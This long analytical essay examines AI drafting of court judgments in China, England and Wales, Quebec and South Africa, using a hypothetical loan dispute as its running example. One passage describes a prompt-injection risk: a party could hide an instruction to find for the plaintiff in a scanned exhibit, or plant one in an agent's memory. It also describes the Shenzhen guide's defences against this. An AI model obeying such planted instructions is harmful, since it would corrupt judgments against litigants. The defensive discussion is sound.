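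China's courts took on 37.5 million cases in 2025, up 10.8% on a comparable basis. Loan disputes like Ms Chen's were the most common civil cases. Courts closed 4.79 million of them at first instance, more than twice as many as disputes over sales contracts, the next largest group. The top court's work report still lists "many cases, few judges" (案多人少) among its main problems.

Without AI, courts would have to hire many more judges to keep up with the growth in cases. The top court and the state's staffing authorities moved 1,353 posts to courts with the heaviest workloads. If every post went to a judge who worked at Shenzhen's pace, those judges would close about a million cases a year, but the national caseload grew by more than 3.6 million in 2025.

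The top court has also tried for more than a decade to get courts to decide similar cases alike. Chinese judges generally do not have to follow one another's judgments, so they can read the same article of law differently for years. In 2013 the court directed all courts to publish their decisions on a single website, China Judgments Online, which held over 137 million by November 2022. *Smart courts, smart justice?* (Papagianneas, 2024) traces how these decisions became the basis for software that recommends cases and monitors decisions. Zhou Qiang, then China's chief justice, wanted courts to use big data to "unify judgment standards". In July 2020 the top court issued trial rules that required judges to search for similar cases in situations such as when the law gave no clear answer or when a court president told them to.

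Two more resources were introduced from 2023. One is a database of more than 5,300 cases that the top court has approved as examples, covering all the common crimes and types of claim. The other is an internal service where judges across the country send questions about the law. By early 2026, they had asked 920,000 questions and received 890,000 answers. The top court credits both resources with making decisions more uniform.

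These resources can give judges conflicting guidance. An approved case shows a judge what the top court thinks is right, while a deviation warning based on millions of past judgments shows her what most judges have done. If most judges have been getting a point wrong, a judge who follows the approved case will set off the warning. The aim of consistency is not enough to decide which of the two a shared system should favour, so its builders have to choose.

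The public is also less able to check for consistency than it used to be. From 2021 the top court published less on China Judgments Online, and researchers cited by Papagianneas found that large numbers of criminal and administrative cases had disappeared. Publication has since picked up, and 10.98 million documents went online in 2025, 13.3% more than in 2024. But judges with internal access can still compare far more cases than a litigant who suspects her case was treated unusually.

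### Poorer regions

If the consistency argument is right, litigants in poorer regions should gain most. A judge in a remote county may have no colleague who specialises in company law, but a shared system would give her the same statutes, approved cases and list of issues as a judge in Shenzhen. One participant in the November consultations said building the case database and question service into the AI system would give parties in different regions "equal, high-quality" judgments. The top court has a separate programme to strengthen weaker local courts. Under a related scheme, Fujian, a rich coastal province, and Ningxia, a poor inland region, exchange staff, but software could reach many more courts than such exchanges can.

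Court technology has so far tended to increase the differences between regions. According to Papagianneas, China's top court set general goals and left local courts to experiment, with big cities in the lead. Jilin moved its ordinary court business online, while Zhejiang worked with the technology company Alibaba on a system for online shopping disputes. The top court now wants all courts on one platform, partly because local systems could not share data. Its trial regions included Tibet, Qinghai and Guangxi, so the platform, at least, is not reserved for rich cities.

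The drafting functions are further behind. Few courts had joined the national pilot by September 2026, when Shenzhen's judges had been using their own system for two years. AsiaNews' *In Shenzhen, AI improves court performance by 50 per cent* warns that without uniform national standards, AI could widen the gaps between parts of China. Liu has pointed out that some courts in poorer regions have lighter caseloads, so those regions would also gain less from faster drafting. Their litigants have most to gain from better legal information, which does not require AI to draft judgments.

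### Supervision of judges

A system can warn a judge that her decision is unusual only by comparing it with other judges' decisions, and her superiors can use the same comparison to supervise her. Critics object that this threatens her independence, because a judge should decide on the law and the evidence without worrying about how her superiors will assess the result.

Supporters often describe supervision as one of the technology's purposes. Shuai Yinan (2020), in *人工智能辅助司法裁判的现实可能与必要限度*, lists guiding and supervising trials, procedures and decisions among the functions of China's assistive systems. Shenzhen's system monitors cases in real time and warns of possible problems. Hong Kong's Legislative Council Secretariat links this to more uniform decisions. China's top court expects its single platform to help court management prevent problems beforehand and warn of them during a case, rather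 than supervise after the event.

Drawing on earlier research into China Judgments Online, Papagianneas suggests that the website may have done more for oversight within the court system than for openness to the public. It put pressure on individual judges over their workload and the quality of their reasons, and it helped the top court extend its control over lower courts. Sprick also sees a political danger, because the top court controls the data behind its language model, Faxin. Faxin is marketed as a model that "steadfastly upholds a correct political orientation".

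A judge can feel this pressure without being ordered to do anything. Suppose the judge in the loan case believes Ms Chen about the scooter because a neighbour gave convincing evidence of the sale. The system warns her that 85% of courts treated similar transfers as repayments, and it will send her judgment to the presiding judge if she finds for Ms Chen. She is free to do so, but she has two more cases to finish that day, and finding for Mr Li would spare her an awkward conversation.

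Supporters reply that the judge remains in charge. Zhang Jun, president of the Supreme People's Court, reaffirmed the assistive principle before the national legislature in March 2026, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026). Zhao Juhua, president of Shenzhen's intermediate court, said in a Xinhua report in China Daily that the system "does not take away judicial responsibility". This settles who answers for a bad judgment, but it does not remove the pressure to conform. A judge personally responsible for her mistakes has a good reason to stay close to what other judges have done, because an error is easier to defend when most of them have made it too.

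A better reply is that litigants need some protection from careless, biased or corrupt judges, and that supervision provides it. The same research on China Judgments Online found that publication could affect how well judges were protected from outside interference, and a record of who changed a draft and when could help a judge show that someone had pressured her. Supervision in Chinese courts also long predates AI drafting. Court presidents and division heads reviewed 14.16 million cases in 2025, equal to about two in five of the cases the courts closed. Software could make it easy to extend the same scrutiny to the rest.

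Courts could get much of the consistency with less supervision by showing a deviation warning only to the judge deciding the case. She would learn that her view was unusual and could reconsider it, and the losing party could still appeal. Participants in the November consultations leaned towards supervision, agreeing that courts must enforce the duty of presidents and division heads to supervise trials, alongside the judge's own responsibility for the decision.

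## The view that AI may draft only after the judge has decided

Many people who would object to AI deciding cases don't object to it writing up what a judge has decided. On this middle view, drafting is clerical help. The judge decides first, the AI writes, and the judge then checks the text and takes responsibility for it. In their guide to AI agents for courts, Meng Tianyi and Liu Zhuang put this as a rule that the judge decides and the agent executes (法官决策、智能体执行).

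### The argument from clerks

The argument for this view starts from the fact that American and Chinese judges already sign judgments drafted by clerks or assistants. Few litigants think such a judgment belongs to the clerk. It is the judge's because she decided the case, went through the text and signed it. If that makes a clerk's draft hers, it should also make an AI's draft hers.

English trial judges mostly write their own judgments, so the practice of clerks is less relevant there, but the same idea of responsibility applies. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), an announcement of new guidance for England and Wales, quotes Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, on judges' personal responsibility "for all material produced in their name". His wording covers text written by an assistant as well as by AI. The guidance also applies to clerks and judicial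 assistants.

But the comparison with clerks does not explain why the judge should decide first. At the California appeals court that Ehrlich describes, a research attorney has probably written most of a tentative opinion before the judges hear argument. If clerks' drafting justifies AI drafting, it seems to justify letting AI draft before the judge decides as well. Supporters of the middle view therefore need a separate reason for the order, and the obvious one is anchoring. Experiments can test whether deciding first protects a judge from anchoring.

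The argument also assumes that a clerk's draft is acceptable only because of what the judge does, but the clerk may be part of the reason.

### How a model differs from a clerk

Suppose the draft in the loan case leaves out the neighbour who says she saw Ms Chen hand over the scooter. If a clerk wrote the draft, he can tell the judge that he left the neighbour out because he thought she was lying, and the judge can decide whether he was right. A model will also give a reason if asked, but it produces the reason the same way it produced the draft, by writing likely text, so the reason may have little to do with why the neighbour was left out. The judge would learn more by checking whether the neighbour's statement was in the material the model received.

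A good clerk also tells the judge when the reasons don't support the decision. If told to write that the 30,000 yuan was a repayment, he might come back and say that he can't reconcile this with the neighbour's evidence. Shenzhen's drafting module won't do that. The system's separate prompts about doubtful points do part of the clerk's job, but only if the software flags the neighbour's evidence as a problem.

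The clerk and the judge also share a file, and the clerk may have sat through the hearing. The model can process a long file without the fatigue a clerk would feel, but it may not receive the whole file. Meng and Liu want courts, as a general rule, to keep raw litigation papers away from an agent until other software has extracted structured information from them. They worry that the agent would follow an instruction to find for the plaintiff that a party had hidden in a scanned exhibit. A clerk who found such an instruction in Ms Chen's evidence would show it to the judge.

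This precaution can hide omissions. If the extraction software leaves out the neighbour, the draft will too, and a judge who compares the draft with the extracted facts will find that they match. She can discover the omission only by going back to the original papers.

An agent that remembers earlier work could also carry a false statute or a planted instruction from one case into all later ones, so Meng and Liu recommend keeping each case's memory separate and wiping it after each task. This would make the agent safer but less like a clerk, whose memory of old cases is part of his value.

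The biggest difference between a clerk and a model is scale. A clerk who tends to disbelieve people without paperwork affects one judge's cases. Zheng reports plans to extend Shenzhen's system to dozens more cities, and a model with the same tendency would affect cases in all of them. If one model drafted in all of China's 4.79 million loan cases a year and a slight slant in its summaries changed the result in one case in a thousand, courts would decide about 4,800 cases a year wrongly, too few in any one court for its judges to notice a pattern.

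Once someone finds a shared mistake, it is easier to correct than clerks' mistakes, because developers can fix the model for every court at once, while retraining thousands of clerks takes longer. But a shared mistake may be harder to find. Clerks make different mistakes from one another, so an appeal judge who reads the work of many courts can spot an odd reading by comparison. If the same model has summarised every file, that reading may recur often enough to seem normal.

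Judges also learn how far to trust a particular clerk. After a year, a judge may know that her clerk is careful with figures but often gets dates wrong. Shenzhen's developers have updated their model several times, so the weaknesses a judge learned to look for last spring may be gone, and new ones may have appeared.

AI drafting may also weaken the training of young court staff. One participant in the Supreme People's Court's November 2026 consultations said that AI assistance raises new questions about how to train them, according to the court's notice of the meetings. Assistants who have never had to write reasons themselves may later become judges who have to check reasons drafted by AI.

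AI drafting can still be acceptable, but a judge can't supervise a model by knowing it the way she knows a colleague. Courts therefore need rules about what she must do herself and what the system must record.

### The assistive principle

China's basic rule is the assistive principle, which the top court set out on 8 December 2022 in a set of opinions titled *Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence in the Judicial Fields*. Article 5 forbids AI to replace the judge in deciding cases, however far the technology advances. Judges may use its output only as a reference, and they make every decision and bear responsibility for it. Users may decline the software's help or stop using it at any time.

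The opinions support AI drafting. Article 8 lists software that helps generate or review legal documents, and "adjudication assistance" for every type of case. Article 6 requires the use of these products, and the results, to be traceable. It also requires a plain explanation of what each product can and cannot do.

No article sets the order in which the judge decides and the AI drafts. The judge in Ms Chen's case could ask for a complete judgment, including the result, and read it before she had thought about the scooter. If she then agreed with it and signed, she would have used the draft as a reference, made the decision and accepted responsibility. The assistive principle therefore permits AI to draft before the judge decides, although it is easy to mistake for a rule that the judge must decide first.

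The date may explain some of this, because OpenAI had released ChatGPT only eight days earlier and few judges had seen a machine write a page of plausible reasons. But Article 16 of the opinions does list large pre-trained language models for legal use among the technologies the court wanted researchers to work on.

The right to decline AI help is also narrower than it looks. Article 5 lets courts use AI output as a reference for supervising trials as well as deciding them, and Article 10 supports deviation warnings. A judge can refuse a draft, but her division head, who is also a user, can presumably still read warnings about her decisions.

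Under the *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) from the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ), nobody may require a judge to justify specifically why she departed from an AI system's proposal. The Chinese opinions contain no such rule, so they protect judges less directly.

They are also court policy, not legislation. According to the Blavatnik School of Government, China has no dedicated law on these tools, and training in them is neither mandatory nor systematic. The lack of training may matter more than the absence of a law, because the assistive principle depends on judges being able to recognise a bad draft.

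Zhang Jun, the top court's president, added little in March 2026. His report to the national legislature contains one sentence on AI-assisted trials, in which he promised steady and prudent development, an "assistive" role for the technology, and that only judges would bear judicial responsibility. Caixin called this a red line in its headline. The sentence establishes who is responsible for a judgment but doesn't specify which parts a judge may leave to the software.

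### The draft opinions of November 2026

The top court's *Opinions on Regulating AI-Assisted Trial Work* (关于规范人工智能辅助审判工作的意见) may set more detailed rules. The court discussed a draft at two meetings in November 2026. Legal Daily reported on 23 November that drafting was still under way, and the court had not issued a final version by early December. The court did not publish the draft with its notice of the meetings, so the participants' comments at the meetings are the best available guide to its contents.

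They all agreed that the judge leads and the technology assists. "Leads" (主导) suggests that she directs the work rather than just approving it. Whether she must also reach a decision before seeing a draft will depend on the detailed provisions.

In comments included in the court's notice, one official suggested putting the red lines and the list of prohibited uses in their own chapter and making them clearer, so the draft probably contains some already. Another wanted generative AI treated separately from AI that analyses large amounts of data. That would help, because the main question about a deviation warning is who gets to see it, while for machine-written reasons it is how the judge checks them.

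Other participants asked for ethical tests before a system is introduced, monitoring while it runs and an evaluation afterwards. One wanted the court to consult more front-line judges, who would know how much checking they can do in a day. Another asked for wording that leaves room for future uses of AI, which the court will find hard to combine with clear prohibitions.

The top court issued a different set of opinions on AI on 7 September 2026. Its 24 articles concern disputes about AI, such as claims over deepfakes and self-driving cars, and do not regulate judges' own use of AI.

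### The Shenzhen guide

Meng and Liu's May 2026 guide comes much closer to requiring that the judge decide before AI drafts. It is the joint work of the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court, the Shenzhen Institute of Big Data, Tsinghua University's institute for internet justice and the University of Hong Kong's law faculty.

Meng and Liu warn against giving an agent only the final task, because an agent told simply to "generate the judgment" has to settle the facts and the law itself, and nobody sees how. The guide therefore requires the judge to decide expressly which evidence to accept, what happened, which law applies and what the result is. In the loan case, the judge would accept the bank record, find that the 30,000 yuan was a repayment, choose the provision on repayment and order Mr Li to pay 70,000 yuan plus 5,000 in costs. The guide does not prevent an agent from then writing the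 reasons, which would presumably count as executing her decision.

It does prohibit agents from offering "adjudication suggestions" (裁判建议) or generating a conclusion with one click. If a judge asks for either, the system must block the request and steer her back. An agent that works through a case in several steps must stop at each key decision until a person confirms that decision.

Shanghai's planned software would break these rules, because it would prompt the judge to confirm a predicted outcome, which is an adjudication suggestion on any ordinary reading. The guide does not bind Shanghai, because the court and its partners offer it only as reference and guidance, and it sets no penalties. But two of China's leading courts now have conflicting plans about who should propose the result, and the top court will have to choose between them or permit both.

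The guide also has a weakness in its wording. It requires the judge to *make* the decisions (作出), but the software's checkpoints only require her to *confirm* them (确认). She can confirm a finding by clicking on a sentence that the system has prepared, without working out what she thinks happened to the scooter, as she would have to do to make the finding herself. She may well do this when she has 30 findings on the screen and another hearing at two o'clock.

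### The position statement in England and Wales

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary published its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* on 9 October 2026. The statement permits AI to support judicial decisions but not to replace them. According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, AI may not determine the outcome of a case or displace the judge's reasoning, assessment of the evidence or discretion. The judge must review, verify and approve every AI output she uses in her work, and she remains "fully accountable" (quoted in Rose, 2026, *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*).

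Whether this would allow AI to draft after the judge has decided depends on what counts as displacing her reasoning. The reasoning is still hers if she has worked out why she disbelieves Ms Chen and the model puts that into good prose. But if she has only a conclusion and the model supplies the reasons for it, the model has done the reasoning, even though she decided first. The Shenzhen guide seems to allow the second case, since it requires her to make a finding about the scooter but not to explain it. The English wording could be strict enough to forbid it, which would bring England close to the view that judges must write their own reasons.

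English judges have not had to settle the point, because they have avoided it in their pilots. They have tried AI on summaries, transcription, redaction, plain-language writing, chronologies and document analysis. New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026) reports another use, which Birss described in April 2026. The judge first prepares a reserved judgment (one given some time after the hearing) in the normal way. AI then suggests changes to anonymise it, which she can accept or refuse. By then she has written her reasons, so this is closer to polishing than to drafting.

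Much of the control over AI in England's courts comes before a judge uses a tool. The statement guides the senior judges and officials who decide which tools to introduce. A steering group under the lead judge for AI must assess the legal, ethical and security problems of each new product or use before it can go ahead. Judges may use only approved tools, with web access switched off. A drafting system like Shenzhen's would have to pass that assessment, and the group could reject it or approve it for only one kind of case.

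CEPEJ recommends the second kind of limit. It would let AI propose drafts that incorporate the relevant case law only in highly standardised procedures, and only after courts had tried simpler uses and found them successful. It suggests starting with cases such as payment orders and small claims, where all the evidence is in documents. A claim for an unpaid invoice would qualify, but Ms Chen's claim would not, because the judge has to decide whether to believe her neighbour.

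### Proof that the judge decided first

The effectiveness of a rule that the judge must decide before AI drafts depends on whether anyone can check that she did. The rules differ more on how to check this than on the principle that the judge should decide first.

| Rule | Must the judge decide before AI drafts? | What would show that she did |
|---|---|---|
| Top court's opinions, December 2022 | No rule on order | Traceable use of the system |
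| Top court president's report, March 2026 | Not covered | Nothing beyond her responsibility |
| Top court's draft opinions, November 2026 | Judge "leads"; details unpublished | Unknown |
| Shenzhen guide, May 2026 | Yes, on evidence, facts, law and result | Forced confirmations and full logs |
| England and Wales statement, October 2026 | AI may not determine the outcome | Her review and approval of each output |

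A signature is the weakest proof that the judge made up her own mind. It shows that she accepts responsibility for the text, but not whether she spent a week on the case or six minutes. Responsibility gives her a reason to check the draft, because a mistake can damage her career, but only if someone discovers it. If the draft misquotes the bank record, Mr Li will complain on appeal. But if it proposes a defensible result and she adopts it without making up her own mind, there may be no mistake to discover.

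A required entry is better evidence, provided the judge writes it herself before she sees the software's draft. An entry such as "I do not believe the neighbour, who could not describe the scooter" shows that the judge had a view and what it was based on, whereas a tick beside a machine's sentence shows at most that she saw it. Courts could ask for two or three such entries on the disputed points without losing much of the time they hope to save.

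Logs can show when the judge took each step. The Shenzhen guide requires a complete log of what an agent does, and a record of the decision process as it happens. In the loan case, the log might show that the judge opened the AI's summary at 9.02, entered 70,000 yuan at 9.04 and asked for the draft at 9.05. She would have entered her decision before requesting the draft, but anyone reading that log should wonder how she weighed the neighbour's evidence in two minutes.

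Logs can also be interpreted in more than one way. A judge could enter a provisional figure just to get the draft, and start to think only after reading it. If the log shows that she generated two judgments with opposite results, she may have been undecided and picked whichever read better, which would defeat the purpose of deciding first. Or she may have been testing a firm decision against the best case for the other side, as a careful judge should.

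The 2022 opinions provide for review by the bodies responsible for the systems, but neither they nor the Shenzhen guide gives litigants access to the records. Mr Li therefore cannot use the records to find out whether the judge decided before she saw a draft, though he has the best reason to ask. Her superiors might be able to, which would make the records another tool for supervising her. CEPEJ goes further for litigants and wants courts to be open about using generative AI to draft decisions and to give all parties equal access to what the AI produced.

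Researchers could study the logs too, but in Shenzhen some of the people who study the system also help write its rules. Much of what outsiders know about how Shenzhen's judges use AI comes from the case study by Liu and Li Xueyao. Liu then co-wrote the Shenzhen guide, and Li was among the scholars who spoke at the top court's November meetings. The guide came out of a cooperation agreement between the Shenzhen court and the Shenzhen Institute of Big Data, according to the institute's *Application Guidelines for "Agent Technology" in the Judicial Field*.

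Someone outside the project should check the claim that judges in Shenzhen usually decide first, even though Liu knows the system well and has been open about its dangers, including the "echo of bias". With access to the logs, an independent team could count how often judges entered a result before the first draft appeared, and how often they changed it afterwards.

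## The view that judges must write their own reasons

Opponents of AI drafting want the judge to write the reasons herself, though she could still use AI to find a passage in a document or put dates in order. They object even to judge-first drafting, in which the judge decides the case before an AI drafts anything, because she can still leave the AI to work out why her decision was right. Quebec's courts adopted a version of this view in joint guidelines signed on 31 August 2026. A month earlier, a South African judge had drawn on similar ideas after a colleague's judgment turned out to cite a case that did not exist.

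### Writing as part of deciding

Suppose the judge in the loan case leaves the hearing sure that Mr Li's 30,000 yuan was a repayment. She starts to write up her reasons and comes to the neighbour who says she saw Ms Chen hand over the scooter. The judge needs to explain why she does not believe the neighbour, and she can't. American judges say that such an opinion "won't write". She goes back to the file and may change her mind.

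With judge-first drafting, the judge enters her conclusion, "repayment", and the model writes the reason for it. It might write that the neighbour's account, with no document to support it, does not prove a sale. That reason is respectable and the judge may agree with it, but she no longer has to find out whether she had one of her own. The argument holds even if models write well. A better model could make the problem worse, because its draft would contain fewer awkward sentences to make her stop and think.

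The argument that writing tests a judge's reasoning justifies keeping AI out of the reasons only if writing exposes weak conclusions and revising a finished draft exposes fewer of them. The claim about writing is plausible but hard to measure, since court files don't record the conclusions a judge abandoned while writing. Writing can also make a judge more committed to her view. Once she has made up her mind, she may write to defend her conclusion, and confirmation bias can affect her own writing as easily as her reading of a draft.

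Whether a judge finds a gap in the draft's reasoning depends on how she revises. If she checks each sentence against the case file, she can find the same gap she would have found by writing the reasons herself. But fluent prose makes the gap harder to notice in a draft, whereas she would encounter it directly when writing.

Supporters of AI drafting can reply that courts already let people decide without writing. Juries in English criminal trials give no reasons, and judges on appeal panels often sign a colleague's judgment. Neither example quite fits, because jurors have to persuade one another and a judge on a panel can argue with the colleague who wrote the judgment. A judge working alone with a model has nobody to argue with unless she prompts the model for counterarguments.

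A better reply is that the judge need not write the whole judgment herself. If she has explained in one sentence of her own why she disbelieves the neighbour, she has faced the hard question in the case, and she would lose very little by leaving the paragraph on interest to a model. The argument therefore supports requiring judges to write their own reasons on the disputed points, but it gives much less support to requiring them to write everything, and almost none in an undefended claim over a credit card bill.

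### The right to the judge's own reasons

Opponents also argue that AI drafting can be unfair to the parties. If Ms Chen loses 30,000 yuan because the judge thought her neighbour was lying, she should be able to read that reason and challenge it on appeal. A model given only the result might write that she lost for lack of documents. She would then spend her appeal arguing about documents, and the appeal court would examine a reason that had played no part in the decision.

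A Quebec ruling shows how a court can turn this view into law, although it concerns a private arbitrator, not a judge. In the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026), a company that runs supervised housing for adults claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from a health authority. The arbitrator heard the parties for half a day and rejected the claim as late. The company and its association asked the court to annul his award, partly because it relied on cases and legal writing that did not exist. Justice Martin Sheehan annulled it in April 2026.

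Quebec law does not allow a court to annul an arbitration award just because its reasoning is wrong, so the invented sources mattered as evidence of who had done the reasoning. The court held that the arbitrator had "delegated part of his decision-making power", according to *When AI Hallucinates the Law* (Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, 2026). Barry Sookman (2026) traces the ruling to the maxim that "he who decides must hear", since a party gets a real hearing only from the person who will decide the case. But the court accepted that clerks and colleagues may help to draft reasons, within limits, as the legal blog Administrative Law Matters points out.

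The argument is weaker where it assumes that the reasons a judge writes are her real ones. A judge may disbelieve Ms Chen because of her manner in the witness box but write about the missing papers, because papers are easier to defend on appeal. Appeal courts generally ask whether the stated reasons support the result and do not try to discover what the judge was thinking. By that standard, a judge who reads the model's reasons, agrees with them and signs the judgment has given the parties what the law requires.

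Opponents can answer that a judge who writes misleading reasons knows that she is doing it. If a model drafts the reasons, she may never notice that they differ from her own. For example, after reading a persuasive page about missing documents, she may sincerely but wrongly remember that they convinced her.

### Clerks and standard forms

Judges already sign text written by clerks, so opponents of AI drafting have to explain why a model should be treated differently. In *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, the lawyer Dario Milo (2026) describes writing the first draft of an arbitration award in 1999, when he was a trainee, for the partner who was the arbitrator. The losing company learned of this from the partner's bill and complained that the arbitrator had delegated the decision to his assistant. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal upheld the award, treating the question as whether the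 arbitrator had "exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues".

That test would allow a good deal of AI drafting, but two details in Milo's account limit the comparison. Milo drafted from the arbitrator's views of the dispute and under the arbitrator's direction, and the court found that the parties had agreed to an assistant doing substantive work. A judge who types in "70,000 yuan" and asks for reasons has given the model far less than Milo received, and courts don't normally ask litigants for that kind of agreement. The practice of using clerks is therefore a good answer to people who object to all AI drafting, but not to those who object to a model inventing reasons for a bare result.

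Opponents of AI drafting can accept standard forms without contradicting themselves. A judge who grants an unopposed payment order may sign a printed form that someone else worded years ago, but everybody can see that it is a form, with the same text for every debtor. A generated paragraph that mentions details of the case, such as a scooter or a neighbour, makes it look as if the judge gave the case individual attention, whether or not the judge did.

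A court could remove the false impression by labelling the machine's work. *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* (Mawson, 2026) describes *Absa Bank v Masina*, a South African dispute of August 2026 over a repossessed Mercedes. The judge disclosed that ChatGPT had reconciled the borrower's payments with the bank's ledger, and had checked the result and was satisfied that it was accurate. Labelling works well for arithmetic, which the borrower can check for himself. Labelling a paragraph about the neighbour's honesty would also remove the false impression, but it wouldn't tell Ms Chen what the judge thought of her neighbour.

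### Choices of value in neutral language

The third argument is that a model's text can make a value judgment look like a finding. Pruss and Allen (2025) develop this argument in *Against AI Jurisprudence* when discussing a related use of AI. Some judges and scholars have suggested asking language models what ordinary people understand by a legal term, hoping to make interpretation more objective. Pruss and Allen reply that inferring an ordinary meaning still requires discretionary decisions, and that applying legal terms always involves value judgments. They add that crowdsourcing the meaning of the law this way lacks democratic legitimacy.

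They were writing about interpretation, but their criticism also applies to drafting. In the loan case, a draft might justify the costs award with the sentence "Having regard to the sum in dispute, 5,000 yuan is reasonable." This makes a choice sound like a measurement. Basing costs on the sum in dispute protects people who owe small debts, while basing them on the hours the lawyer worked protects their creditors. A judge who writes the sentence has to choose a basis, but one who only reads it may not realise that there was a choice.

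If the judge entered 5,000 yuan before the model wrote anything, she did choose the figure. But the next judge who looks up the case will find both the figure and the standard used to assess it, and may apply that standard to a claim where it makes a bigger difference.

Others put more weight on judgment that no rule captures. Blake (2026) notes in *Don’t use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision* that the Quebec court in the arbitration case saw a risk that AI's rigid logic would not suit decisions that call for discretion. Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, argues that in judging "impression as well as moral and emotional response are important". According to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*, he wants judges to check AI-generated material for nuance, context and moral sensitivity as well as accuracy. That advice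 assumes that judges can find and supply what is missing, so it does not rule out AI drafts.

Judges, too, hide value choices behind neutral language, and did so long before AI. "This court holds" can introduce a personal preference as easily as a rule of law. A model may even help a judge choose openly, because it can list in seconds three ways of measuring reasonable costs and whom each one favours. The argument about hidden values is therefore the weakest of the three for keeping AI out of the reasons, and a much stronger one for requiring models to show the judge the assumptions in their drafts.

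### FJL v TGO

In *FJL v TGO* (2026), a case in the High Court of South Africa, a divorced father wanted to move two children from a private school to a state school. An acting judge, a practising lawyer who sits temporarily, ordered that they stay where they were. In March 2026 the same judge ordered that they remain there while the father tried to appeal. He brought an urgent appeal against the March order. Shortly before three judges heard it in May, his lawyers sent them a list of discrepancies in the acting judge's ruling.

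The mother's lawyers agreed that the 11 discrepancies were real, though the table in the appeal judgment has 12 entries. In several, the case existed but the reference led to a different one. One quotation attributed to a criminal case combined passages from two other judgments. The acting judge had also cited *Lubbe v Volkswagon SA*, a case that did not exist, in five paragraphs. The ruling attributed some of the false references to the mother's advocate, who had supplied none of them.

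Two of the three judges, Wright and Mahosi, thought the order was correct and declined to discuss AI. Justice Ingrid Opperman agreed that the appeal should fail but wrote separately. She considered AI the most plausible explanation, certainly for the *Lubbe* case, but did not find that the acting judge had used it, because the acting judge had not yet had a chance to explain.

Her reasoning starts from section 34 of South Africa's Constitution, which gives everyone the right to have a legal dispute decided in a fair public hearing before a court. She argues that invented cases and jumbled quotations are not law because others must be able to find and check the law. She quotes the Constitutional Court's description of giving reasons as "a discipline which curbs arbitrary judicial decisions", and concludes that a judgment must reflect the judge's considered view. She would have held that the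 father's right was infringed if she had been able to find that AI generated the reasoning and that a machine was the true decision-maker.

Justice Opperman supports the opponents less than she first seems to, because she insists that judges do their own reasoning but does not require them to do all their own writing. Her hypothetical breach involves both AI-generated reasoning and a machine that really decided the case, and a judge who decides before the AI drafts would dispute that the machine decided. She also lists "drafting support" among the uses that seem generally accepted in Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States, provided the judge verifies the output.

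She then reconsidered the March order using genuine authorities, reached the same result, and announced that she would send her judgment to the body that regulates lawyers. India's Supreme Court had been stricter four weeks earlier, in a bank case that she quotes. It declared that a decision relying on a fake precedent is "no decision in the eyes of the law", even if the fake had no bearing on the outcome. The ruling did not restrict legitimate uses of AI. The rule on fake precedents gives judges a strong reason to check their citations, but it burdens the parties. In the school case, it would have required a new hearing over an order that all three appeal judges thought was right.

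The appeal also offers opponents of AI drafting a good argument unrelated to false citations. The March order could stand only in "exceptional" circumstances. Justice Wright held that these could include common troubles if they were important enough to the children. Justice Opperman thought this conflicted with the Supreme Court of Appeal, which had required something out of the ordinary. She found that the way the father had engineered the crisis met this requirement. Both upheld the order, but a mother with an ordinary complaint about unpaid school fees would have a better chance under Wright's reading. A model told only to uphold the order could have produced either set of reasons, and the judgment would then have rested on one of two rules of law without the judge having chosen between them.

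### Quebec's guidelines

The false citations that troubled Quebec's judges were in a commercial fraud judgment worth more than 120 million dollars. La Presse reported in March 2026 that the judgment cited case law that did not exist, which added urgency to the courts' work on rules, according to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026). The defendants are appealing and allege that the judgment cites fake Supreme Court of Canada decisions. National's *Where’s the source for this?* adds that nobody has confirmed that AI was involved, so Quebec's courts, like Justice Opperman, were responding to a suspicion.

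Four chief judges signed the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, which cover the Court of Appeal, the Superior Court, the Court of Québec and the municipal courts. Under these guidelines, judges should not use generative AI to carry out legal reasoning, analyse facts, weigh evidence, determine the outcome or draft any part of the analysis or justification in a decision. The chief judges added in their announcement, the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), that AI cannot do the work of judging "même en partie" (even in part).

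The guidelines are recommendations, though the wording is firm in places. A judge "must not" use AI if the purpose or effect is to formulate the reasons for a decision. The courts set out no penalty for a judge who does so.

AI may help with the descriptive part of a judgment. A judge can ask it for a chronology of facts she has already identified or a summary of testimony, as long as she checks everything against the source. The courts allow AI to restate what someone said, but not to select what is relevant or credible. In the loan case, a model could summarise the neighbour's evidence, but the judge would have to decide whether it mattered.

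The Toronto lawyer Dmitry Shniger agrees that AI should not draft reasons, but he finds this line unworkable. In Julius Melnitzer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (Canadian Lawyer, 2026), he says it doesn't account for AI's strength, which is pointing out inconsistencies. A deeper problem is that any summary shorter than the transcript leaves something out, and whoever decides what to leave out is deciding what is relevant.

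Judges may use AI to correct the language of other texts they have written, but they should not put draft judgments into an AI tool at all, even for polishing. The courts give confidentiality as a reason, since none of them has a secure, approved tool. That reason will no longer apply if they get one. The ban on using AI to draft reasons rests on a more lasting principle, that judges, unlike software, are accountable. The courts also argue that generative AI does not understand the law and only simulates reasoning. This is a riskier basis for a lasting rule, because a judge impressed by a new model may conclude that the rule no longer applies.

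The Quebec guidelines come with an optional checklist that judges can use to check whether they worked out their own analysis before consulting the AI tool, did not use its text as the starting point for their reasons, and kept a record of their earlier thinking. Quebec leaves that record to the judge, whereas the Shenzhen guide relies on software to log each step.

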